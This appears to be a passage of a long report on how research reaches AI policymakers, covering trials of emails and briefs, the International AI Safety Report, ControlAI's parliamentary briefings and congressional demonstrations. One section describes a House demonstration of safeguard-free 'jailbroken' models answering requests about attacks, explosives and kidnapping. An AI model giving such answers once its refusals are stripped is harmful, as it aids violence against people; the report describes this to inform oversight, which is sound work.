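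A larger trial, reported in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (2023), measured what legislators said in public. Scott, Collier and colleagues randomly assigned 3,034 offices of state legislators on health committees to receive emails and 1,016 to receive none. In their method, called SCOPE, researchers write fact sheets of one or two pages that answer questions legislative staff have recently asked. They email these under their own names, with a short note on why the subject matters now and an offer to answer questions. Each office in the first group received up to 75 such emails between March 2020 and March 2021. On average, each mailing led to two substantial exchanges with policymakers or staff, such as a request for a meeting.

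The researchers then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for roughly 200 phrases associated with research. In the year before the trial, the email and control groups had used such language about equally often in posts about health. During the trial and the three months after it, legislators in the email group produced an estimated 24% more of these posts than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 48%. The absolute difference was small. Legislators averaged 1.59 posts with the emails and 1.36 without, or about one extra post for every four legislators. About 70% of legislators had no such posts.

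Posts that mentioned data or analysis rose by 67%, and those that used research concepts such as risk factors rose by 28%, but posts about producing or sharing new research fell by 69%. (The paper's abstract gives 31%, apparently because somebody misread a ratio of 0.31 as a 31% drop.) Scott and colleagues suggest that offices with a steady supply of fact sheets may have felt less need for new studies. If so, good summaries could slightly reduce demand for research.

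SCOPE is good evidence that repeated, well-timed emails can change what legislators say. It is much weaker evidence that the fact sheet format mattered, because the control group received nothing, and a phone call or a ten-page report might have worked as well. The researchers also did not check whether the posts were accurate or whether anyone voted differently. Legislators in both groups share buildings and sometimes staff, so the emails may have reached some of the control group and made the effect look smaller than it was.

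Beynon and colleagues tested how a policy brief affects readers' beliefs, because surveys of policymakers disagreed about how useful briefs are. In one survey, 79% called briefs valuable, though critics thought some of its questions were leading. In another, covering Africa, Latin America and Asia, briefs ranked among the least useful sources. Beynon's team invited more than 75,000 people on development mailing lists to take part, and 807 completed the first questionnaire. Four in five had a master's degree or a PhD and most worked for aid organisations, so they were probably more interested in research than the average legislator.

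A quarter of the participants received a placebo, an existing brief on another subject. The others received a three-page brief on whether farming programmes improve children's nutrition, either with no opinion piece, with one by a named expert, or with the same piece credited to an unnamed research fellow. The evidence in the brief was thin. About half the participants had no view beforehand on how strong the evidence was for bio-fortification (making crops more nutritious). About half of those who had a view thought the evidence was strong or very strong, which was too optimistic.

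Compared with the placebo, the brief raised the share of people with an opinion on the strength of the evidence by 27 percentage points for bio-fortification, 20 for small fisheries and 17 for home gardens. People who formed an opinion for the first time also gave ratings closer to the evidence than people who already had one. On a scale from 1 (weak) to 4 (very strong), the first group rated the evidence for bio-fortification 1.9 on average, while the second group's average moved only from 2.7 to 2.4. Average ratings did not change significantly overall. The journal version, *What is the impact of a policy brief?* (2013), concludes that the brief helped some readers form an opinion but did not change existing opinions. However, in one breakdown, readers of the version with the named expert gave bio-fortification significantly lower ratings, so a small effect on existing opinions remains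 possible.

The most optimistic readers rated the brief as more convincing than other readers did, even though it contradicted their views, and then mostly kept those views. A minister who praises a brief may therefore not have changed their mind because of it.

The trial also suggests that people are more likely to pass on a message than to look into it. Of the 141 participants who had planned to tell someone about the main message, 84 reported a week later that they had done so. Of the 99 who had planned to read the full study, only 26 had. These figures are self-reported, and only 262 of the original 807 participants were still responding by then. Readers of the real brief, taken together, were not significantly more likely than placebo readers to have passed it on. Brief writers should still assume that many people will hear the main message second-hand and that few will check it against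 the full study.

If these results carry over to AI, a brief will have most effect on a legislator who has no view yet. Briefs would therefore have more effect on narrow, unfamiliar questions, such as how to test a model for hacking skills, than on whether AI needs regulating at all. But the brief in this trial reported inconclusive evidence and gave readers little to act on, so a brief with a clear finding might have more effect.

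### One report at several lengths

Analysts can publish both a short document and a complete one. The main example in AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

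The second edition of the International AI Safety Report opens with a one-page list of seven developments since the first. A three-page executive summary follows, and then about 130 pages of chapters. Each section starts with a box of key information and covers what has changed since the last edition, what evidence is missing and which problems policymakers face. There is also a separate extended summary for policymakers. A staffer with five minutes can read the list, and one preparing a hearing on cyberattacks can go straight to the seven relevant pages. Journalists also publish shorter versions that the report's writers don't control, such as the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

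Each layer has to be accurate by itself because many readers will see only one. The 2026 edition mostly manages this, though its longer versions don't always include more of the caveats. The one-page list says that AI companies added safeguards because tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Only the executive summary adds that practical obstacles may still stop such people, and that it is hard to tell how much. On cyberattacks, the one-page list attributes the evidence of criminal and state use to AI companies' own analyses, while the executive summary states that use as fact.

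The writers added two shorter Key Updates in 2025 because AI was changing too quickly for an annual report. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *First key update* (2025), dates the first, on capabilities and their implications for risk, to 15 October. Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025), on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November. The annual edition still goes out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition, which used evidence published before December 2025, reported that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December 2026, the strongest models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even allowing for the difference between "reliably" and "often", a staffer still relying on the February figure in December would have been badly out of date.

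The second edition is also narrower. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first covered, and concentrates on risks from the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues explain that the evidence on these risks is the most uncertain and that other bodies cover the rest. One of those bodies is a United Nations scientific panel, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). To help readers work with this uncertainty, the second edition of the AI Safety Report also includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios, which range from AI progress stalling to speeding up.

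Neither edition recommends specific policies. The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. It doesn't say which mistake is worse. This restraint probably helps keep more than 30 countries and international organisations involved, including China and several close US allies. It also means somebody else has to turn the findings into options before an official can approve anything.

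The record of how officials have used the report consists mostly of distribution and praise. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. India's, by Ashwini Vaishnaw, links AI safety to fair access to computing power and data, which has no section of its own in the report. That looks like symbolic use in Weiss's sense. The press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), said in advance that the findings would inform discussions at the AI summit in India that month. The Australian department also has web pages for the second update and the 2026 edition, listing the Australians who took part. None of this shows that a government chose differently because of the report, though the report may have changed some officials' thinking without anyone recording it.

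### Whether governments should approve the summary

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists draft a Summary for Policymakers, and government delegates then go through it line by line until they all accept every sentence. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, which governments accept as a whole without editing. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few academics.

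The drawback is that any government can object to a sentence that embarrasses it. The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's 2014 report, complained in an open letter that delegates would not approve that part of the summary until almost three-quarters of the text was cut. The full chapter kept the material, but most officials read only the summary.

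In the AI Safety Report, the writers have full discretion over the content, and the panel nominated by governments and international organisations gives only technical feedback. This protects the text from diplomatic editing and makes it quicker to produce. The two Key Updates came out less than six weeks apart, which would hardly be possible if governments had to approve every line. But no government has committed itself to any of the findings. For a subject that changes within months, speed is probably worth more than formal agreement. Agreement could become more important if countries begin negotiating a treaty on AI and need a set of facts that none of them disputes.

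### When a chatbot makes the summary

A staffer can now paste even a carefully layered report into a chatbot and read the output instead. The US House has bought Copilot licences for its staff, and the UK government has encouraged its officials to use AI. Its *AI Playbook* (2025) calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages". The government also built its own tool, Redbox, to summarise policy documents and help prepare briefings. In a trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Copilot and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service. That average is based on users' own estimates and does not measure whether the summaries were accurate.

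In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested whether language models' summaries made conclusions broader than the studies justified. They had ten models summarise scientific abstracts and articles, and compared 4,900 of the summaries with the originals. In a typical case, a treatment that "was effective in this group of patients" becomes one that "is effective". In another, a finding becomes a recommendation.

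Most of the models overgeneralised in their summaries, and three of them (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) did so in 26 to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Asking a model to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse, so a staffer who adds that instruction may get a summary that overgeneralises more. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones.

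These rates don't describe the chatbots that staffers use now, since much stronger models have replaced all ten. The human comparison was also demanding, because the experts were summarising medical research for doctors. A junior staffer with an hour to condense a report on AI testing might overgeneralise as often as the chatbots did. In the invented example, a human intermediary left out that nobody was defending the network. A chatbot adds another step at which caveats can be lost, and the brief it summarises may already have lost most of them. Analysts can reduce the risk a little by putting the main condition in the same sentence as the result ("broke into an undefended network") instead of in a later section on limitations. This seems likely to help human readers too, though the trials above didn't test it.

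AI can also write the brief. For *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues asked members of the public who should do what about the harms of AI in the news media. They reduced the answers to 228 proposals, had a second group rate them, and used a language model to turn the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers. An expert on the team then checked whether the sheets were useful.

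Participants had often named a particular company or branch of government. Before using the model, the researchers merged these into general categories, so "Congress" and "Federal Government" both became "Government". This made the answers easier to rank but removed some detail, so a member of Congress who reads that the public wants the government to act may not be able to tell whether people meant Congress.

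## Briefings in person

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter he had drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible. They gave it to Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, and Sachs waited until 11 October for an appointment. He later told a Senate committee that leaders see so much printed material that he had wanted to read this material aloud. Roosevelt told an aide that the matter required action, and a government committee on uranium met ten days later. But its first grant for experiments was only $6,000, and the United States seriously committed to a bomb only about two years later, after a British technical report concluded that one was feasible.

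### What a meeting adds to a document

It is harder for a staffer to leave a meeting early than to stop reading a brief. A staffer who divided 20 hours a week evenly among 20 issues would have one hour for AI, and a 45-minute briefing would take most of it.

Meetings also let people ask questions they would be embarrassed to put in writing. When García Martínez began briefing British parliamentarians for ControlAI, about 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. Parliamentarians and staff welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions". Someone writing a brief has to guess which of these questions the reader would ask, and answering all of them would make the brief too long.

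Some objections rest on unstated assumptions. After hearing about the risks, one parliamentarian told ControlAI that a company's board would stop it from building a dangerous system, because that is what boards are for. Other listeners assume that an AI system has to be conscious or evil before it can deceive its developers. A presenter who hears only "that won't happen" can ask why and respond to the assumption behind it. A written brief that spends three pages on how AI systems deceive people wouldn't address the objection of a reader who accepts all of that but trusts the board to intervene.

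Finally, a presenter can end a meeting with a request and see the response. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes a parliamentarian who interrupted an explanation to ask what one person could do about the problem. García Martínez now brings up next steps earlier. Requests are also a better test of interest than compliments, because British parliamentarians rarely tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time. Signing a statement, introducing a colleague or offering to sponsor an event takes at least some effort.

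All of this works just as well for a lobbyist with a bad argument. People who are new to a subject can't easily tell which claims other experts would dispute, and they can't ask a critic to check a conversation as they could a written brief. García Martínez advises presenters to say how certain they are and to admit when a question is outside their expertise. But the same post presents it as settled that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, which many AI researchers regard as an open question.

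### A trial in Congress

The strongest evidence on briefing legislators' offices comes from a randomised trial of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration programme, which Crowley, Scott and colleagues report in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. The trial took place during the 2019–2020 Congress and focused on child and family policy.

In the programme, a trained policy associate first meets a congressional office, often in person, to find out what it is working on and what evidence it needs. The organisers then form teams of researchers with the right expertise and train them in how Congress works, how to explain research and what the lobbying rules allow. Each team meets an office that needs its knowledge. The office can then ask for more, such as a fact sheet, testimony at a hearing or comments on the wording of a bill. The long-term aim is for staffers to keep calling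 the same researchers when new questions come up.

Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers to the programme or a control group. The control offices received research-based material that was already public, and the control researchers received a conventional training course. Surveys began in January 2019, the programme started in April, and staff answered a second survey about six months after the first. The evaluators also read the bills the offices introduced in the programme's first six months.

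In that time the offices introduced 2,029 bills and resolutions. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of the 405 contained language about research evidence. The main result is that 23.3% more of the offices in the programme than of the other offices introduced at least one bill with such language. This is a difference in the share of offices, not in the number of bills. It is unclear whether the difference is relative or in percentage points, but either would be a large effect for a few meetings. About 65% of all the offices introduced such a bill, so with two groups of equal size the split would be roughly 72% against 58% if the difference is relative, and 77% against 54% if it is in percentage points.

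Offices in the programme were about 21% less likely than the comparison offices to introduce a child and family bill without any research language. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce a bill on the subject, and their bills had not differed in the six months before the trial. The programme therefore seems to have changed only how offices wrote their bills.

The surveys showed less. Staff in the programme valued research for understanding issues 7% more than control staff did, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). They did not value it significantly more for making specific decisions or for defending positions. One barely significant result in three comparisons is weak evidence, though it fits Weiss's view that research mostly changes how officials understand a problem. The programme also affected the researchers. Those in the programme kept up their contact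 with policymakers over the year and learned more about the lobbying rules, while those in the control group had less contact as time passed.

The measure of research use was generous. A bill counted if it cited a study, gave statistical results or called for new research, such as by asking an agency to look into something. An office could also add a citation to a bill it had already decided to write, which would be symbolic use. Six months is too short to see whether the bills passed. The offices had agreed to take part, and the team that evaluated the programme also ran it. Since the programme combined meetings with training, fact sheets and repeated contact, the trial can't isolate the effect of the meetings.

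### Mayors in Brazil

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a Brazilian experiment that went further and measured what governments did. The researchers worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association that trains mayors and represents them in the capital. At the association's 2016 convention in Brasília, they randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 attending mayors from municipalities with 5,000 to 100,000 inhabitants and invited them to an optional session.

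The session lasted 45 minutes. An experienced local presenter explained what an impact evaluation is, described letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and went through studies showing that such letters increase payment. The mayors left with a printed policy brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials, usually in the finance department, whether their municipality sent reminder letters. They reached at least one official in 81% of the municipalities.

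In the control group, 32% of municipalities sent the letters. Attending the session raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points, or about a third. But only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, even though they were already at the convention, so the average effect across everyone invited was probably about 4 points. The smaller number is the better basis for budgeting similar sessions, because organisers also have to find and invite the people who don't attend.

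Hjort and colleagues think the evidence itself persuaded the mayors. More than a year later, the groups still differed in their beliefs about how well the letters work, and beliefs had changed among tax officials as well as mayors. If the session had only reminded mayors that they wanted to collect more tax, other tax policies should have become more common too, but financial incentives for paying on time did not. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation without any studies to support it would have worked as well. They also didn't compare the session with sending mayors only the printed brief.

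Their other experiment gives some reason to think that the studies mattered more than the presenter. 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, read about evaluations of early childhood programmes privately on a tablet. On average they gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn a study's result, and they changed their estimates after seeing it, more so if the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their estimates at all. So a meeting isn't necessary to change a politician's mind, at least briefly. The session in Brasília may have helped mainly by showing mayors studies they would otherwise never have seen.

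These officials changed their views more than the development professionals who read Beynon's policy brief. Readers of the brief who already had opinions mostly kept them. The tablet gave a specific estimate of how well a programme worked, while Beynon's brief reported that the evidence was inconclusive. Analysis of AI risks is more often inconclusive, like Beynon's brief.

### Whether the results carry over to AI

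A reminder letter is cheap, brings in money and has no organised opponents, and a mayor can adopt it without asking a legislature. A law requiring safety tests for frontier models has none of these advantages. It needs many votes, some of the richest companies in the world may oppose it, and researchers disagree about how large the risks are. The mayors also heard the evidence from their own association, which was working with researchers at well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues warn that officials may respond differently to evidence from a think tank, an academic or a journalist, and this presumably applies to campaign groups too.

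Some AI decisions do resemble the Brazilian one, though. A governor can tell state agencies to list the AI systems they use, and an agency head can ask for test results before buying a model. For cheap measures that one official can order, the Brazilian result is probably a fair guide. For legislators, the congressional trial suggests only that an office already planning to write an AI bill may put more research into it after meeting researchers. Neither experiment gives much reason to expect a briefing to reverse a legislator's public position.

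### ControlAI in the UK Parliament

ControlAI has run the best-documented campaign of briefings on AI, though nearly all the data come from ControlAI itself. It began contacting British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no connections in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for people with a known interest in AI, which was slow, then found that emailing parliamentarians without an introduction worked better than expected.

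Parliamentarians who accept get a 45-minute briefing, usually from two ControlAI staff. The presenters show them which scientists and company heads signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, then explain how AI systems are built and why developers may lose control of them. ControlAI then asks them to sign its own statement, which describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. The presenters also ask which colleagues might be interested. Follow-up meetings deal with specific steps in Parliament.

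Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians present and 14 with only staffers. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. García Martínez noticed little difference between the parties. It mattered more whether an attendee had a background in computing, experience with environmental problems or a child working in technology.

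By May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians had signed. A year later the rate was about 48.5%, according to an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. By then ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatories after 16 months. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 sat in the other legislatures.

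The 48.5% figure excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting started. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than 40 of the 125 signatories were probably not persuaded by a meeting. According to the evaluation, constituents' emails alone account for only about 5 to 10 signatures. Colleagues may have persuaded many of the others. García Martínez recalls that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get and that growth was then steady up to about 40 or 50, after which existing supporters began to introduce others and meetings became easier to arrange.

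The rate also rose over time. If the presenters won over a third of the people attending the first 70 or so meetings and 48.5% across all 160, they must have won over about 60% in the later meetings. They may have improved, and a list of colleagues' names makes signing feel safer. But introductions may also have brought in people who already agreed, and AI was in the news more. García Martínez mentions sexualised deepfakes as one outside cause of parliamentarians' growing interest.

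### How it compares with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety. The staff figures below are their estimates of how many people worked on Parliament.

| Campaign | Who signed or joined | Time | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 1–2 |
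| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs, on a parliamentary motion | 3.5 years | 10–20 |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 signatories of open letters | 3 years | 0.5–2, informally |
| Results UK | More than 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 6–8 |
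| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown |

The two evaluators conclude that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate in the comparison group, with fewer resources and advantages than the others, and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI. Some ControlAI staff founded it and are still members. Much of the data came from ControlAI, which also had the chance to comment on a draft. The evaluation discloses all this and invites criticism.

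Counting only MPs makes ControlAI look less exceptional. About 46 of its signatories were MPs, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour also averaged about 35 MPs a year, apparently with fewer staff working on Parliament, while the People's Pledge signed up 87 in its only year and the Big Ask averaged about 118. But the other campaigns had advantages. Zero Hour has more than 75,000 registered supporters, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask. The People's Pledge started with sympathetic newspapers and polls showing that most voters wanted a referendum. When ControlAI started, according to the evaluation, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. ControlAI still did well for a small group with an unfamiliar cause.

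The Big Ask also shows that MPs' signatures on a motion can matter, even though MPs sign such motions freely because signing demands almost nothing of them. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and the bill became law in 2008.

### What a signature shows

The campaign has no control group, so nobody knows how many of these parliamentarians would have spoken about AI anyway. People who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more worried than those who ignore the email, and the conversion rate leaves out everyone who ignored it. Hjort and colleagues dealt with this problem by choosing at random whom to invite. ControlAI could similarly randomise the order in which it contacts the parliamentarians it hasn't yet approached, then compare what the early and late groups say in debates. Contact between the two groups could hide part of the effect, as in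 the SCOPE email trial, but even an underestimate would be more informative than the conversion rate.

A signature doesn't commit anyone to a vote, and for a Labour MP, signing this statement amounts to asking the government to do what it has promised. Signing still carries some political risk, however. Several MPs and staffers told ControlAI at the start that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", though more than 100 people then did.

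ControlAI and its supporters answer the criticism that signing takes little effort by pointing to what followed. MPs called for a ban on superintelligence in December 2025, and members of the House of Lords raised the subject in two debates the next month, one of them about an international moratorium. Speaking in a debate takes more preparation than signing, and opponents can respond. On 18 March 2026, a group of MPs proposed an amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, to a government bill on cybersecurity.

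### What became of the amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, led the proposal that became known as the "kill switch" amendment. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would not have created a shutdown power directly, but said that regulations "may" give a minister the power to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. The minister could have used this power only in an emergency, when AI had helped to compromise important computer systems and this posed a catastrophic risk. Parliament would have received a report within seven days of any shutdown, and the minister would have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI".

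Eleven MPs backed Sobel: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. At least two of them had signed ControlAI's statement. On 2 June, Sobel told MPs that AI and data centres were one of two kinds of national emergency that needed long-term planning, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). Sobel may have been unusually receptive to begin with. In the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel mentions a degree in information systems.

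That transcript is from 16 June, when the Commons debated the amendment together with many others. MPs voted on three of the others and rejected them all, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They did not vote on Sobel's, and the bill passed without it.

In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", as Kelly reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). The government refused, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model was still available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report. More signatures wouldn't answer this objection, because it is about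 whether the policy would work. ControlAI could reply that shutting down a system inside Britain might still protect British infrastructure that depends on it, or that other countries might copy the law.

A month later the government added its own clause on AI to the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the clause to 19 October and gives its purpose as finding out how security incidents involving AI happen and preventing repeats. Smith's critical article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

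ControlAI's briefings may have made ministers more willing to include AI in this bill, but there is no good evidence that they did. The government had rejected the power that ControlAI's supporters wanted and chose different powers, at a time of growing concern about the newest models. On the scale used to rank evidence of influence, ControlAI achieved public statements and the text of a proposed amendment, but not a law.

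One reason may be that ControlAI mostly briefed people who don't control what the government accepts. A government with a majority can usually defeat an amendment it dislikes, however many backbenchers were well briefed. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. These figures don't show undue influence, because ministers are supposed to meet companies. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office, which may matter more than dozens of meetings with backbenchers.

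### Meetings with congressional staff

In the United States, presenters usually meet with a staffer. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time ControlAI employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. In Britain, parliamentarians attended nine in ten of García Martínez's first briefings. A staffer can't commit the member on the spot and has to explain the subject to the member later, without the presenter there to answer questions. American briefings therefore depend more on what the presenter leaves behind, such as a one-page handout.

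Earlier accounts suggest that these staffers needed the basics as much as British parliamentarians did. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who met at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Some belonged to Judiciary Committee members. Two months later, a member of Congress did not know that people can't simply read how a language model reaches its answers. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is.

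Mass_Driver used these stories to argue for hiring more advocates, and estimated that AI governance in the US had three researchers for every advocate. But Mass_Driver chose which stories to tell. A district director also mostly handles constituents' problems, so one who doesn't know about data centres is weak evidence of what the staff who write bills know. Congress has probably learned more about AI since then, too. The stories are better evidence that offices lacked basic facts than that meetings led anyone to act on those facts.

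The whistleblower example is the most useful of the three because an office can act on a gap in a law. A staffer who learns that a law leaves out AI developers can start drafting a fix that week, but one who learns that superintelligence may be dangerous still has to work out what to put in a bill. The example also fits the congressional trial, in which most of the staff surveyed were legislative assistants or held similar jobs, and the clearest effect was on the wording of bills.

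## Live demonstrations and incidents

People who brief officials on AI risk usually ask them to accept a forecast, and an official who doubts it can find an expert who shares the doubt. A demonstration shows officials what an AI system can already do. Someone who has watched a system find a weakness in software can still dispute how often that would happen or how much damage it would do, but can hardly deny that the system is able to do it. Demonstrations also require less trust in the researcher, because legislators mostly judge a study by its source's reputation but only have to believe that a demonstration wasn't rigged.

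An incident, in which a system does something harmful or unexpected outside a presentation, has the same advantage as a demonstration, and nobody staged it to persuade anyone. No one seems to have tested either on legislators in trials comparable to those of emails and meetings. The evidence consists of cases, most from 2026, and many of the people who describe them either took part or spoke anonymously.

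### Two demonstrations in Congress

On 22 April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security hosted researchers and students from the University of Nebraska at Omaha, who let House members type questions into AI models that had no safeguards. The group works at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre that the Department of Homeland Security funds. The session was closed to the public but open to every House member (Nickel, 2026, *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI*). The models came from American and foreign developers, and the organisers concealed their names.

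Students and members asked the models about attacks, explosives and other violence, and the models gave detailed answers (NCITE, 2026). Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chair, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and said an answer appeared in under three seconds. NCITE also gave reporters a comparison in which its researchers had put the same request for an attack plan to an ordinary model, which refused, and to one that could no longer refuse, which complied. This design is better than showing the second model alone because it lets people see what the safeguards do.

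Members said the session gave them new urgency about regulating AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and wanted guardrails. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck by how easily anyone could get most of the tools and said Congress was "light years behind".

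The session could not show whether the models' answers were correct or useful. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said that the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. But a model can give a confident answer that is wrong or that repeats information already available in a library, and a person with a correct answer would still lack the nuclear material. Judging the answers would take a weapons expert, and neither Nickel nor NCITE mentions one checking them.

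Three weeks later, on 13 May, the same committee watched Anthropic's live demonstration of Mythos, a model that the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking skills. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) relies on a committee aide, who said the demonstration let members see how such a model finds software flaws and reasons about them. Members then discussed how to keep America's lead in computing power, how to stop China from getting advanced chips, what safeguards the models needed and which federal agencies were using Mythos. The aide came away convinced that agencies urgently needed access to the best American models so they could fix flaws before an enemy exploited them.

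Several of the members who mattered most missed the closed briefing. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Ogles, Bennie Thompson (the committee's top Democrat), and Delia Ramirez (the subcommittee's top Democrat) were absent. Staff were due to tell Ramirez about it. An absent member who gets a summary relies on someone else's report, so a demonstration depends more than a written brief does on having the right people in the room. Ogles was planning a hearing on Mythos anyway.

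The two sessions seem to have led members towards different policies. Members talked about guardrails after using models without safeguards, but after watching Mythos they talked mostly about who should have access to it and how to stay ahead of China. Different members may have attended each session, and the account of the Mythos session comes from only two or three people. Still, the difference is what one would expect if the choice of demonstration affects which response seems obvious.

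### From a White House briefing to an executive order

Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, also alarmed the White House. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that a White House briefing had helped to spark Vice President JD Vance's concern about the latest models. On an April call with the heads of the largest AI companies, Vance said that such models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and told them, "We all need to work together on this." In February 2025, by contrast, he had warned an international summit that too much regulation could kill the industry.

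The account of the call comes from anonymous sources, and the timing is unclear. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) cites a CNBC report of a call a week before the release, with a partly different list of executives, so there may have been two calls. These reports also don't describe what happened at the briefing, which could have included a live demonstration or just been an official with some slides. They are therefore evidence more about the effect of a newly observed capability than about the effect of watching it demonstrated.

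By early May the administration was considering an order on testing frontier models. Mythos was probably not the only reason. The Commerce Department had already agreed with several AI companies to test their models before release, and one source told Axios that work on a related plan, for the Pentagon to lead tests of the AI that governments use, began before Mythos (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*). But Mythos does seem to have made testing a higher priority. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was privately unhappy with how slow the response to Mythos was.

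The resulting draft was mild. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release, and one clause ruled out using the order to create a mandatory licence. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, point out that the drafters anticipated the objection that this would amount to licensing in practice and answered it in the text.

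On 21 May the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. President Trump said, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it." He added that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

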